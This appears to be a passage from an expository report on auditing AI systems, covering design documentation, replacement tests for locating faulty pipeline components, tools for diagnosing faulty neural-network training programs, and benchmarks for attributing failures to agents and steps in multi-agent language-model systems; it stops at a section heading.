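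Fewer than 5% of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed referred to an established standard or certification, and only about a quarter discussed the direct involvement of outside suppliers. An auditor who needs an error rate for a bought-in component may have nobody to ask. Davis and colleagues compare this unfavourably with aerospace, where independent auditors follow a common standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. Their database searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic work, so practice inside companies may be better than it appears in the literature.

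### Whether a system's design is enough to understand it

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that auditors could understand any system well enough to govern it if developers gave them good design documents. Somebody had reasons for deciding that the system was fit for some purpose, and an auditor can ask for those reasons, along with the goals, assumptions and trade-offs behind the design. She can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll therefore regards inscrutability as a choice by the people in control, who could have designed the system to be open to examination. He calls it malpractice when they apply machine learning without considering what it should capture and the results are bad.

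He puts little weight on explanations of the internal mechanism. Such explanations may be plausible stories that make a bad design seem credible, and people trust one another's decisions without knowing how brains produce them. A lender can reject a credit model without tracing its calculations if it relies on the quality of applicants' clothes, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

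Design documents record what people intended, so they miss effects like that of the kettle's lid. They also go out of date. Kroll concedes that developers rarely follow idealised methods faithfully, and that poorly documented development is remarkably common even where the software has significant effects on people. He proposes testing as a remedy. Programmers often regard a program's tests as its most reliable and up-to-date documentation, because a test that no longer matches the program will fail.

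That remedy is weaker for a learned component, because the tests cover only a sample of inputs. If the test pictures of bears also had snow in them, the bear detector would pass. Kroll could fairly call this bad testing, since a careful developer would have included bears on grass, but the developer first has to suspect that the background matters.

Kroll is most convincing about responsibility. A company cannot excuse a harmful system by saying that nobody understands neural networks, because it chose to use one and had some reason to think it would work. Finding a fault is a different task. Suppose the documents show that the answer writer should copy numbers exactly, but tests show that it gets numbers from tables wrong 8% of the time. The company knows enough to stop using it for tables, but not whether the cause is the training data, the way the program lays out tables as text, or something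 inside the network, and each would need a different repair.

The documents are still useful to an auditor who separates what a component was intended to do from what tests show it does. On the retriever's sheet, she would write the date and result of the latest test beside each entry. An entry without a result records only what somebody intended the retriever to do.

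## Finding the faulty part of a pipeline or a training program

When the leave service gives a wrong reply, an auditor who reads the logs may find errors in every component's output. To learn which errors mattered, she can replace one component's output with a correct one, run the rest of the service again, and see whether the failure disappears. This replacement test requires much less knowledge than model-based diagnosis, because she can run the answer writer on a set of passages instead of having to predict what it will do with them.

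### How the replacement test works

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, explains the test with a system that looks for Siamese cats in photographs. A detector crops the picture around the cat, and a classifier decides whether the crop shows a Siamese. Suppose the system misses one. If the detector cropped the picture to a pile of rocks, the classifier was right to answer "no" and the detector is clearly at fault. But if the detector cut off only part of the cat, a skilled person might still recognise the breed, so either component could be to blame. Ng suggests drawing the correct box by hand and running the classifier again. The failure counts against the detector if the classifier now recognises the Siamese, and against the classifier if it doesn't.

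For a pipeline in which A feeds B and B feeds C, the steps are:

1. Replace A's output with a correct one and run B and C. If the final output is now right, attribute the failure to A.
2. Otherwise, replace B's output with a correct one and run C. If the final output is now right, attribute the failure to B.
3. Otherwise, attribute the failure to C.

Repeating this for 100 failures gives a count for each component, which helps developers decide what to improve first.

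In the parental leave case, the auditor would replace the five passages with passages from the new policy. If the answer writer then replied "twenty", she would attribute the failure to the retriever, although the real fault was that the old policy was still in the collection. She can discover this by treating the collection as the first component: she removes the old policy from a test copy, runs the whole service, and checks whether the reply changes to "twenty". She can only find faults this way in things she has thought of replacing.

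Step 3 has a related weakness, because it attributes the error to C without testing C. Ng describes a self-driving car with separate components for detecting cars, detecting pedestrians and planning a path. If the car steers badly even with perfect information about cars and pedestrians, the step attributes the failure to the path planner. But the planner may be missing other information, such as the position of the lane markings. Ng suggests comparing the planner with a person who receives only the same information. If the person can't plan a better path, the planner is not at fault, and the designers need to add a component that detects lane markings.

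The same comparison helps define a correct output for the answer writer. A specialist should write the best reply she can from the five passages the answer writer received. If she just typed in the right answer, she would repair every wrong reply but learn nothing about the answer writer.

### A captioning system that people repaired by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues applied the replacement test to the image-captioning system that produced the caption about a cake with a blender on top. The system has three models: a detector that can list only 1,000 different words, a language model that writes captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker that chooses among the captions.

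The researchers took 1,000 pictures and paid online workers to rate the system's captions. Other tasks asked workers to correct the components' outputs:

- For the detector, they added missing objects and activities and removed wrong ones.
- For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly, and the system then dropped these.
- For the reranker, they saw its ten best captions and picked up to three that fitted the picture.

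The researchers put the corrected outputs back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the new captions. Correcting all three components and rating the results cost $1,850.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions overall | Bad captions that became satisfactory | Good captions that became unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
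| Language model | 59.3% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| All three | 86.9% | 74.6% | 4.2% |

Correcting the reranker produced a larger overall gain than improving the detector, which the system's designers had assumed would help most. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend working on the reranker first.

An auditor who wants to explain the failures might draw a different conclusion from the same data, because correcting the detector repaired slightly more of the bad captions than correcting the reranker did. Correcting the reranker gave the larger overall improvement only because correcting the detector also spoiled one in six of the good captions. Some of these changes may reflect workers rating similar captions differently the second time, but the difference between the components is large. Testing only the failures would not have revealed this damage, so an auditor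 should also run the replacement test on some of the system's successes.

The results also depend on which corrections the workers could make. They could remove the language model's bad captions but not write better ones, so the small effect of correcting the language model may partly reflect a weak correction. The reranker's correction had an advantage, because workers chose between finished captions much as other workers would later judge them. Even so, for 19.2% of the pictures, most workers could not find a suitable caption among the ten.

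### Why blame is hard to assign

As in the teddy bear example, a more accurate list of words can lead to a worse caption. After workers corrected the activities in another list, the system wrote "A woman holding an office". Correcting the activities alone left the share of satisfactory captions almost unchanged, at 57.1%, while correcting the objects alone raised it to 69.1%. The detector's original lists had many more wrong objects than wrong activities, so correcting the objects could improve the captions more.

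Two errors can also cancel each other out. If the retriever wrongly puts the newest policy last and the answer writer has learned to favour the last passage, a developer who corrects the ranking will make the replies worse and might blame the new ranking.

Other failures disappear only when someone corrects two components together. If the retriever misses the right table and the answer writer misreads tables, correcting either one still leaves a wrong reply. Some failures remain even after someone corrects every component's output. One photograph in the captioning study showed a guitar, which the system could not name because the 1,000-word vocabulary chosen for it did not include "guitar".

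It is hard to tell from overall scores how often components interact in these ways. In the captioning study, the separate corrections raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting everything raised it by 29.1. These two figures could be close even if many captions involve interactions, because the total of 27.5 contains two errors that can offset each other. It counts a caption twice if either of two corrections would repair it, and it leaves out a caption that needs both.

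### Dividing the blame between two components

Suppose the auditor collects 100 failed replies from the leave service. A specialist corrects the retriever by picking the best five passages in the collection, and corrects the answer writer by writing the best possible reply from whatever passages the answer writer received. Correcting the retriever alone repairs 40 failures, correcting the answer writer alone repairs 25, and correcting both repairs 80.

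One correction alone repairs 40 of the 80 failures, and the other alone repairs 25. At most 65 failures therefore need only one correction, and at least 15 need both, provided that the second correction never undoes the first. The number that need both is higher if some failures can be repaired by either correction. With ten such failures, 55 need only one correction and 25 need both.

The auditor might now want to report how many failures each component caused. If she corrects the components one at a time and counts for each the additional failures that its correction fixes, the counts depend on the order in which she corrects them.

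| Order of correction | Failures attributed to the retriever | Failures attributed to the answer writer |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 40 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Answer writer first | 80 − 25 = 55 | 25 |
| Average of the two orders | 47.5 | 32.5 |

Whichever component she corrects second gets the blame for every failure that needed both corrections. Under Ng's procedure, she would follow the flow of data and correct the retriever first, so the two components would share the blame equally. In the self-driving car, neither detector depends on the other, and Ng says swapping their order might give slightly different but still valid results. In the leave service, however, the order changes the attribution of 15 failures in 100, which could matter a great deal if the employer had bought the retriever and the answer writer from different companies.

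Averaging over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, removes the arbitrary choice of where to start. It is a reasonable way to divide a bill for the repairs, but 47.5 is not a count of specific failures that the retriever caused. The auditor should also report the original results, which are more useful for deciding what to do. A developer with time to improve only one component should choose the retriever, since correcting it repairs 40 failures and correcting the answer writer repairs 25. If the developer has already found a much better answer writer, improving the retriever as well could repair up to 55 more.

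Neither component explains the other 20 failures. In some, the citation checker may have held back a correct sentence. In others, the clerk may never have uploaded the policy, so the right passage wasn't there for the specialist to choose. Step 3 of Ng's procedure would attribute all 20 to the citation checker, so the auditor should first replace the checker's decisions with correct ones and see how many failures remain.

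The auditor also needs to allow for chance, because some questions may get a right answer the second time without any correction. If that happens for 15 of the 100 failures, some of the retriever's 40 apparent repairs might have happened anyway. To measure the retriever's effect, she should run each question several times with the original passages and several times with the corrected ones, and compare how often the replies are right.

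Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, because each component can be either corrected or left alone. Three components give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. The method also assumes that data never flows in a loop, which is often false for language-model agents that pass work back and forth.

### Errors that cascade

Correcting outputs by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers look for patterns in a system's records first. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) applies a set of methods called Pandora to the same captioning system. Pandora groups pictures by topic, such as snowboarding or kitchens, then builds a decision tree for each group to predict when the system will fail. A branch might show that the system fails 95% of the time when fewer than 80% of the detector's words are right and the reranker has fewer than five satisfactory captions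 to choose from.

Some of these trees use workers' corrections, while others use only the components' own confidence scores, which take almost no effort to collect. An auditor could use a tree to choose which failures to study, but not to determine which component caused them. Cluttered pictures, for example, might confuse the detector and the reranker independently, and the detector's mistakes would then predict failures that they didn't cause.

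Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, try to trace how errors spread through a pipeline when nobody knows the right output for each component. They change the input in a way that shouldn't matter much, such as adding fog to a photograph, and compare each component's output before and after. They tested a railway inspection system in which a detector finds objects beside the track and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. For example, when it finds a speed sign, it calls a classifier that reads the limit.

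The detector passes if it reports no new objects in the foggy picture, gives the remaining objects the same labels, and draws nearly the same boxes around them. A classifier passes if its answer stays the same. The system as a whole fails the test if any component fails. Chowdhury and D'Souza then calculate a score for each component i:

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which component i failed its own checks) ÷ (all failed tests)

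They divide each score by the sum of the scores to obtain the component's share of the blame.

The detector had the highest published score for every type of image damage, and fog affected it particularly badly. However, the published scores can't be the shares that the formula defines, because those should always add up to 1. The scores add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and 0.25 for one kind of visual noise.

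A more basic problem is that the scores can blame a component for a fault that began earlier in the pipeline. Suppose an auditor rewords questions to the leave service and finds 50 cases in which some output changes when it shouldn't. The retriever's passages change in 45 of them and the answer writer's reply changes in 40. The scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the answer writer gets 47% of the blame, though its reply may have changed only because the passages did. In the railway system, if fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the classifier never runs, but the published algorithm still adds a fault to the classifier's count.

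Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against always blaming the first component that fails a check, because an earlier component may have made a subtle error that its checks missed. They also acknowledge that the records show which events happened together, not which caused which. They tested the method's accuracy by using it to estimate the performance of three image classifiers, and the estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. But those classifiers never feed one another, so the test provides little evidence about cascades.

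An auditor could combine the method with the replacement test. Suppose the service answers "twenty" when a question uses the term "family leave" and "sixteen" when the same question uses "parental leave". She can give the answer writer the second wording with the passages that the retriever found for the first. If it now answers "twenty", the difference came from the passages. If it still answers "sixteen", the answer writer responds differently to the two wordings. She doesn't need a specialist to choose the passages, but she does need to know which reply is right.

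### Faults in the program that trains a network

If the replacement test suggests that a learned component is at fault, the auditor may want to know whether its developers made a mistake in training it. The program that trains a network is ordinary code, and developers choose most of what it contains. They set the number of layers and the number of units in each. They also choose the loss function, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimise, and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

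*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that judged from photographs whether a car crash was minor, moderate or severe. It was right about 32% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve if the three classes were equally common. A programmer asked for help with it on Stack Overflow, and according to the accepted answer, it had three faults. The last layer did not have exactly three units, one for each class. The loss function and the function that turned the last layer's outputs into a prediction were both unsuitable for more than two classes.

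Fault-localisation tools look for such mistakes in two ways. Some check the program without running it, for example to see whether each layer's output has the right shape for the next. Others monitor training. If the loss stops falling, jumps up and down or becomes an invalid number, the tool compares these symptoms with known faults. It may also examine the gradients, which determine how each weight changes. If they shrink almost to zero, the network stops learning, and if they become huge, training becomes unstable. Units that always output zero are another warning sign.

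Jahan and colleagues built a tool called DEFault that uses both kinds of evidence. They trained it on 14,652 programs, which they made by altering 60 real ones. It found all three faults in the car-crash program, while four older tools found none. On 52 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected a fault in 94% and named at least one correct category of fault in 63%. The best older tool, DeepFD, did so in 52%, a difference of six programs.

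Different faults in a training program can also share symptoms. In another program, DEFault correctly reported an unsuitable loss function, too few passes through the training data and badly sized layers. It also wrongly reported a fault in the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. The unsuitable loss function had made training stall, which a faulty optimiser can also do.

### A comparison of the tools

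*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compares four specialised tools with GPT-4, a general language model, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen were working programs with one fault deliberately inserted. The other nine came from Stack Overflow and contained up to five faults each.

Recall is the share of the real faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. Kim and colleagues first compared each tool's answer with the known fix. They then searched for other changes that worked at least as well, and gave the tools credit for those too.

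| Tool | What it inspects | Recall, known fix | Precision, known fix | Recall, any fix found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The program's code | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | Training signals, using classifiers trained on faulty programs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | The program's structure, using 23 rules | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Structure and training signals, using ten rules | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
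| DeepDiagnosis | Training signals, using rules | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 found far more of the faults than DeepFD and took about 15 seconds per program, while DeepFD took over four minutes because it retrained each network 20 times. GPT-4 had the advantage of giving six or seven suggestions on average, and one of the researchers decided by hand which type of fault each suggestion described. But this can't explain most of its lead. For the inserted faults, GPT-4 usually named no more than five types and always included the right one, whereas five types picked at random from the study's list of 16 would include it less than a third of the time.

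A better reason for caution is that GPT-4 may have been trained on many correct versions of these programs. The inserted faults were in programs for standard exercises, such as recognising handwritten digits. The other faults came from Stack Overflow questions, whose public answers may also have been in the training data. GPT-4's recall was lower for the Stack Overflow programs, at 0.62 for the known fixes. Newer language models would probably score higher, but an auditor should be less confident about any model's performance on a company's unusual, unpublished program.

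Kim and colleagues also had trouble finding real faults they could reproduce. They started with 58 programs from DeepFD's collection and kept only nine after checking that the fault was visible and that the published fix improved the network. Jahan and colleagues took their 52 test programs from the same collection, so their 63% may include programs whose recorded fault was not the real problem.

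The search found an average of 69 alternative fixes for each inserted fault and 28 for each program from Stack Overflow. This suggests that a poorly performing program often has no single faulty line, even though people wrote all of it. For example, if a network learns too slowly, a developer might raise the learning rate or train for longer. An auditor who insists on finding a single fault would have the same difficulty here as with the retriever and the answer writer.

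### Repairing a program without finding the fault

Kim and colleagues also tested ways of repairing the programs automatically, this time on 30 faults. Random search tries random combinations of settings. HEBO and BOHB choose each new combination using the results of earlier ones, and AutoTrainer checks for particular training problems and applies a ready-made fix. Each of the three search methods had a time limit of 20 times the faulty program's training time. The table shows how much of the gap between the faulty program and the correctly repaired one each method typically closed.

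| Method | Gap closed (median) | Programs significantly improved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 28 of 30 |
| HEBO | 55% | 19 of 30 |
| Random search | 55% | 17 of 30 |
| BOHB | 45% | 19 of 30 |
| AutoTrainer | 18% | 10 of the 21 it could handle |

Random search did about as well as the more sophisticated search methods, perhaps because these programs had around 15 settings to adjust, while earlier tests that favoured HEBO and BOHB had about six. With 50 times the original training time, random search improved 23 programs, and HEBO did slightly better.

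A successful repair does not necessarily reveal the fault. Random search, HEBO and BOHB typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings, so their repairs gave little indication of which setting had been wrong. GPT-4 changed fewer, but it wasn't diagnosing the programs either. The researchers asked it for good settings without telling it which ones were faulty, and the results hardly changed when they did tell it in a preliminary trial. GPT-4's settings produced the same average error for all eight faulty versions of a program that estimates where a person is looking, so it apparently recommended settings that suit the task regardless of the fault.

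This helps a developer who only needs a working network, but an auditor who has to explain a past failure would need to do more. She could restore the old settings in the repaired program one at a time to see which bring the problem back. This is the replacement test again, except that each trial requires retraining the network, several times if the results vary. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody has developed a good way to reduce such repairs to the changes that matter.

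### When the training program is correct

These tools look for programs that train networks badly. Kim and colleagues accepted an inserted fault only if it clearly worsened the network's results on test data. Like Jahan and colleagues, they left out faults in the training data. A fault that does not affect the test score would therefore have been excluded from both studies. The bear detector that relied on snow, for example, could have had suitable layers, a sensible learning rate, a steadily falling loss and an excellent test score.

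Some newer tools examine the data as well. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that runs up to 80 checks on the data, the trained model, and the split between training and test sets. Language models then combine the results into a report with suggested repairs. In a project to measure food waste from photographs, the tool found that 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training set, so the developers had been testing the network largely on categories it could not have learned. The training and test pictures also differed in brightness and colour because the people who took them had not followed a standard procedure.

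An auditor could easily miss such a fault if she read only the training code. But DeepFix has had little testing, and its developers have published only this one case, from an unnamed company. The checks also cover general properties of data, such as missing values and duplicates, and a tool would need much more information about bears to flag snow as irrelevant.

Suppose the answer writer in the leave service starts rounding numbers after extra training, turning "17 weeks" into "about four months". The auditor might find that the training examples contain many rounded numbers because the people who wrote them wanted to sound friendly. The training program made the network imitate its examples, as its developers intended, so the repair is to change the examples.

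The auditor may also find nothing wrong with the examples. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same program can produce different networks from the same data. Two networks might score equally well on the test questions and still treat an unusual question differently, because neither the examples nor the loss function determined how to treat it. If only one network rounds numbers in tables, she will not find the reason in the code or the data, which are identical for both. She would have to compare the two networks' weights and activations.

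## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

In the leave service, text passes through three components once, in a fixed order. Many newer systems instead use several agents. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and decides what to do next as it goes. The developer gives each agent a role in a prompt, and the system logs their actions. Magentic-One, for example, has five agents, including an orchestrator that plans the work, an agent that operates a web browser and an agent that reads local files.

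Faults can be hard to find in such a system, even though every part has a name, a written job and a record of its work. As Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a small error such as an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through several rounds of work, making its origin hard to find. Tracing the error by hand is slow. Three experts needed 84 hours to label 184 failed runs for the first benchmark of this kind, or about 27 minutes a run. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to another language model, called the judge, and asking it which agent went wrong and at which step.

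### The decisive error

The experts worked for Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who define the target in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

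The decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1. This definition applies the replacement test to one action at a time.

Suppose the employer adds a team of four agents to answer questions about leave balances. The planner splits up each question and sends the reply, the searcher looks up figures in the personnel records, the calculator does the arithmetic, and the checker compares every figure in the draft with the records. An employee asks how many days she will have left after taking five days off in June. Her allowance is 25 days, she carried over 3 from last year, and she has already taken 10, so the right answer is 13.

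| Step | Agent | Action | Reply if only this step is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the figures but names a folder that no longer exists | 15 |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds the records anyway, but reports 5 days carried over | 13 |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 25 + 5 − 10 − 5 = 15 | No mistake to correct |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the draft | 13 |
| 5 | Planner | Sends "15 days" | No mistake to correct |

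The planner's mistake at step 1 made no difference, so Δ(planner, 1) = 0. Correcting the searcher at step 2 would have given the right answer. So would correcting the checker at step 4, because the checker would then have sent the draft back. Both of these mistakes have Δ = 1, and the searcher's is the decisive error because it came first.

The result depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' wording, the later actions are also corrected. Taken literally, this means that correcting the planner's mistake would also correct the searcher's, so the harmless mistake at step 1 would become the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition so that the run continues from the correction without further corrections. The table follows this version, which seems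 closer to what everyone intends.

However, hardly anyone makes the correction and reruns the system. Zhang and colleagues' experts read the logs and judged what would have happened, so the benchmark's answers are expert opinions. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also infers the effect of a correction without running it.

### When failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for a different step: the earliest one after which every possible continuation of the run ends in failure.

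Under this definition, the checker is responsible for the failure in the example. It could still have noticed after step 2 that the records showed 3, not 5, but after step 4 no remaining agent had the job of checking. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

Chen and colleagues' formula alone would not give this answer, because the planner might have checked the records again at step 5, so failure was certain only once the wrong reply had gone out. They avoid this problem by assuming that a later agent will recover an error only if recovery is part of its role. Applying their definition therefore requires knowing what each agent is meant to do.

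A developer who follows the first definition would fix the searcher's misreading of records but leave a checker that misses wrong figures, and one who follows the other would do the reverse. An auditor would do better to report both mistakes and say which came first and which agent should have caught it.

### How often judges find the right agent and step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 systems on questions that take several steps to answer, such as those needing web research. One system, Magentic-One, has logs of 5 to 130 steps. An algorithm assembled the other systems, creating a new team of agents for each question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The judge, GPT-4o, looked for the mistake in three ways: it read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed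 to contain the mistake.

Later papers reused the benchmark. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph before judging it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompts newer language models directly. The table gives the percentage of logs for which each judge named the right agent and the right step. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to the original question.

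| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| CHIEF | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
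| Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the whole log, but on the short logs this method named the right step less often than chance. Reading step by step made it better at naming the step but worse at naming the agent. That method would fail in the leave-balance example because the judge would stop at the planner's harmless mistake. With halving, the judge has to guess which half of the log contains the fault, because a log has no equivalent of the midpoint measurement that shows this in a chain of inverters. With all three methods, step accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs.

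The newer models are much better, even without a special method, but their figures are rough. Zheng and colleagues' percentages suggest that they tested about 63 short logs and 28 from Magentic-One. Opus 4.8 would then have found the right step in 11 of the 28 Magentic-One logs, and its true rate could easily be from 24% to 58%. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have seen it in training.

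An auditor might be satisfied with an answer close to the right step. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps, GPT-4o's score on the Magentic-One logs rose to 43% when it was given the whole log. A judge may also be useful for looking at many failures together. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. A developer could use this to decide what to improve first, but it would not explain what went wrong for a particular employee.

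### Following an error through the log

CHIEF divides a log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It also links each step to the steps whose results it used. A language model then writes a standard for each subtask, stating its goal, what it needs beforehand, the evidence to check and the conditions for success. A judge works backwards from the end of the run, comparing each subtask with its standard, and narrows the search to an agent and then a step. It ignores errors that a later step corrected.

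These standards resemble function sheets written after the failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the standards and the graph are both critical to CHIEF's accuracy. However, CHIEF also uses worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the two collections that supplied Who&When's questions. Someone auditing a company's own system would probably have no comparable solutions.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, focuses on how errors spread. It starts where the failure became visible and traces the information back through the log. It labels steps as sources of an error, carriers that pass it on, or deviations that were later corrected. In the leave-balance example, the calculator would be a carrier. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action, because such a failure can occur without a wrong figure passing between steps. Its step accuracy was 4.40 percentage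 points above the previous best on the short logs and 3.45 points above it on those from Magentic-One. The published percentages imply 58 Magentic-One logs, so the second gain is two more correctly identified steps.

Another graph method, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), links two steps only if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses a language model to check these conditions. DCFA improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

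Graphs do not always help. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small network to find faulty agents and steps, using a simple graph that linked each step to the next. When they replaced these links with ones inferred by a language model, step accuracy fell by about six percentage points on coding and mathematics tasks. An inferred graph can contain false connections, which could mislead an auditor.

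Jiang and colleagues' network also depended heavily on having seen similar systems in training. It found the right agent in 81% of 790 test runs that resembled its training data, and the right step in 63%. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 46% and 20%. Its predictions were more useful there as input to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy they raised from 22% to 43%.

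All these methods reason about a correction without making it. Chen and colleagues let a judge restart a run at a suspected step, change the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and observe the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The reruns were too short to show whether the task would have succeeded, so they could not confirm that an error was decisive. Chen and colleagues stopped the reruns early because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and correcting a step often did not make the run succeed.

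### What role descriptions and inputs add

Chen and colleagues also ran the nearest thing to a test of whether documented functions help to locate a fault. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, a system that assembles its own teams, and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool use they treat as separate components. They varied what the judge received:

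- The outputs are each agent's messages and the results of its actions.
- The inputs are everything an agent received before acting, including messages from other agents.
- The metadata describe the system as a whole. They include the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, the design documents and the program code.

The judge was GPT-4o, with access to the right answer or the test results. One version read everything at once, and the other used simple tools to look up individual steps.

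| What the judge received | Agent, all at once | Step, all at once | Agent, with tools | Step, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the total gain. With tools, the judge's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent that caused a failure and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step, relative increases of 22% and 76%.

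Adding the metadata to the outputs alone raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, or about five runs, which could be chance. Adding it when the judge already had the inputs raised accuracy by seven to nine points. This makes sense if a role description mainly helps the judge compare what an agent received with what it did. To clear the calculator of blame for "15 days", the judge has to know both that the calculator only does arithmetic and that the searcher gave it 5 days.

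This is encouraging evidence for functional descriptions, but the experiment was not designed to isolate their effect. The metadata contain much more than roles, and the program code alone might account for the gain. The inputs probably contained some of the role descriptions too, because a system usually sends an agent its prompt each time it acts, so the judge may have had them even without the metadata.

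The benchmark's definition of failure also favours a judge that knows the agents' roles, because the experts blamed a checker if checking was its job. The gain might have been smaller with Zhang and colleagues' definition, which depends only on which correction would have made the run succeed.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment is less direct. Their network normally uses information about the agent that took a step to evaluate that step. Without this information, step accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.1%, while agent accuracy hardly changed. But the information included both the agent's role and a summary of its actions, and either could have produced the benefit.

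*CoLFA* (2026) instructs its judge to assess each action against the agent's task and the information the agent had at that step. This is a sensible rule for human auditors too. An auditor who followed it would not blame the calculator, which did its own job correctly with the figures it had.

A cleaner test would give every judge the same inputs and outputs and change only the role descriptions. Some judges would get true descriptions, some would get false ones, such as one that assigns the checker's duties to the planner, and some would get none. If false descriptions lowered accuracy by more than true ones raised it, auditors would need to verify a role before relying on it.

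### What happens inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a judge that names the wrong step has failed to find the right one or only failed to report it. For each of seven small language models with public weights, they trained a probe that scores every step using a weighted sum of the model's activations. They then compared the highest-scoring step with the step given in the model's answer.

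On the short logs, the probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the models' own answers were right in 11% to 24%, even with the best of three ways of asking. On the Magentic-One logs, the probes were right in 18% to 29% of cases and the answers in 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers.

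The researchers also tried to get the models to use this information in their answers. Attention heads are parts of a language model that control which earlier words influence the next one. The researchers looked for heads that focused on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced the answer. They then used the step that the first group focused on most to adjust the second group's output. This "grafting" raised step accuracy on the short logs to between 22% and 38%. It worked less well for some models on the longer logs, where the largest model, Qwen 7B, reached only 11%, compared with 29% for its probe.

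The probes may be less impressive than they look, partly because they learned from labelled examples that the models did not have when they answered. Activations at the end of a step are also likely to reflect which agent was acting and how far the run had progressed. In the Magentic-One logs, the decisive errors tend to come early, and the web-browsing agent makes more of them than any other agent. A probe could do fairly well by learning these patterns, even if the model had not recognised any mistake. Zheng and colleagues could check this by training the same kind of formula on only the step number and the agent's name.

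They also argue that larger models are not consistently better at this task. That is true among the seven small models they tested, but when asked directly, every commercial model they tested was better at naming the step than all seven. For now, an auditor trying to find the right step would gain more from using a stronger model as the judge than from probing a weak one.

### Disagreement and shared causes

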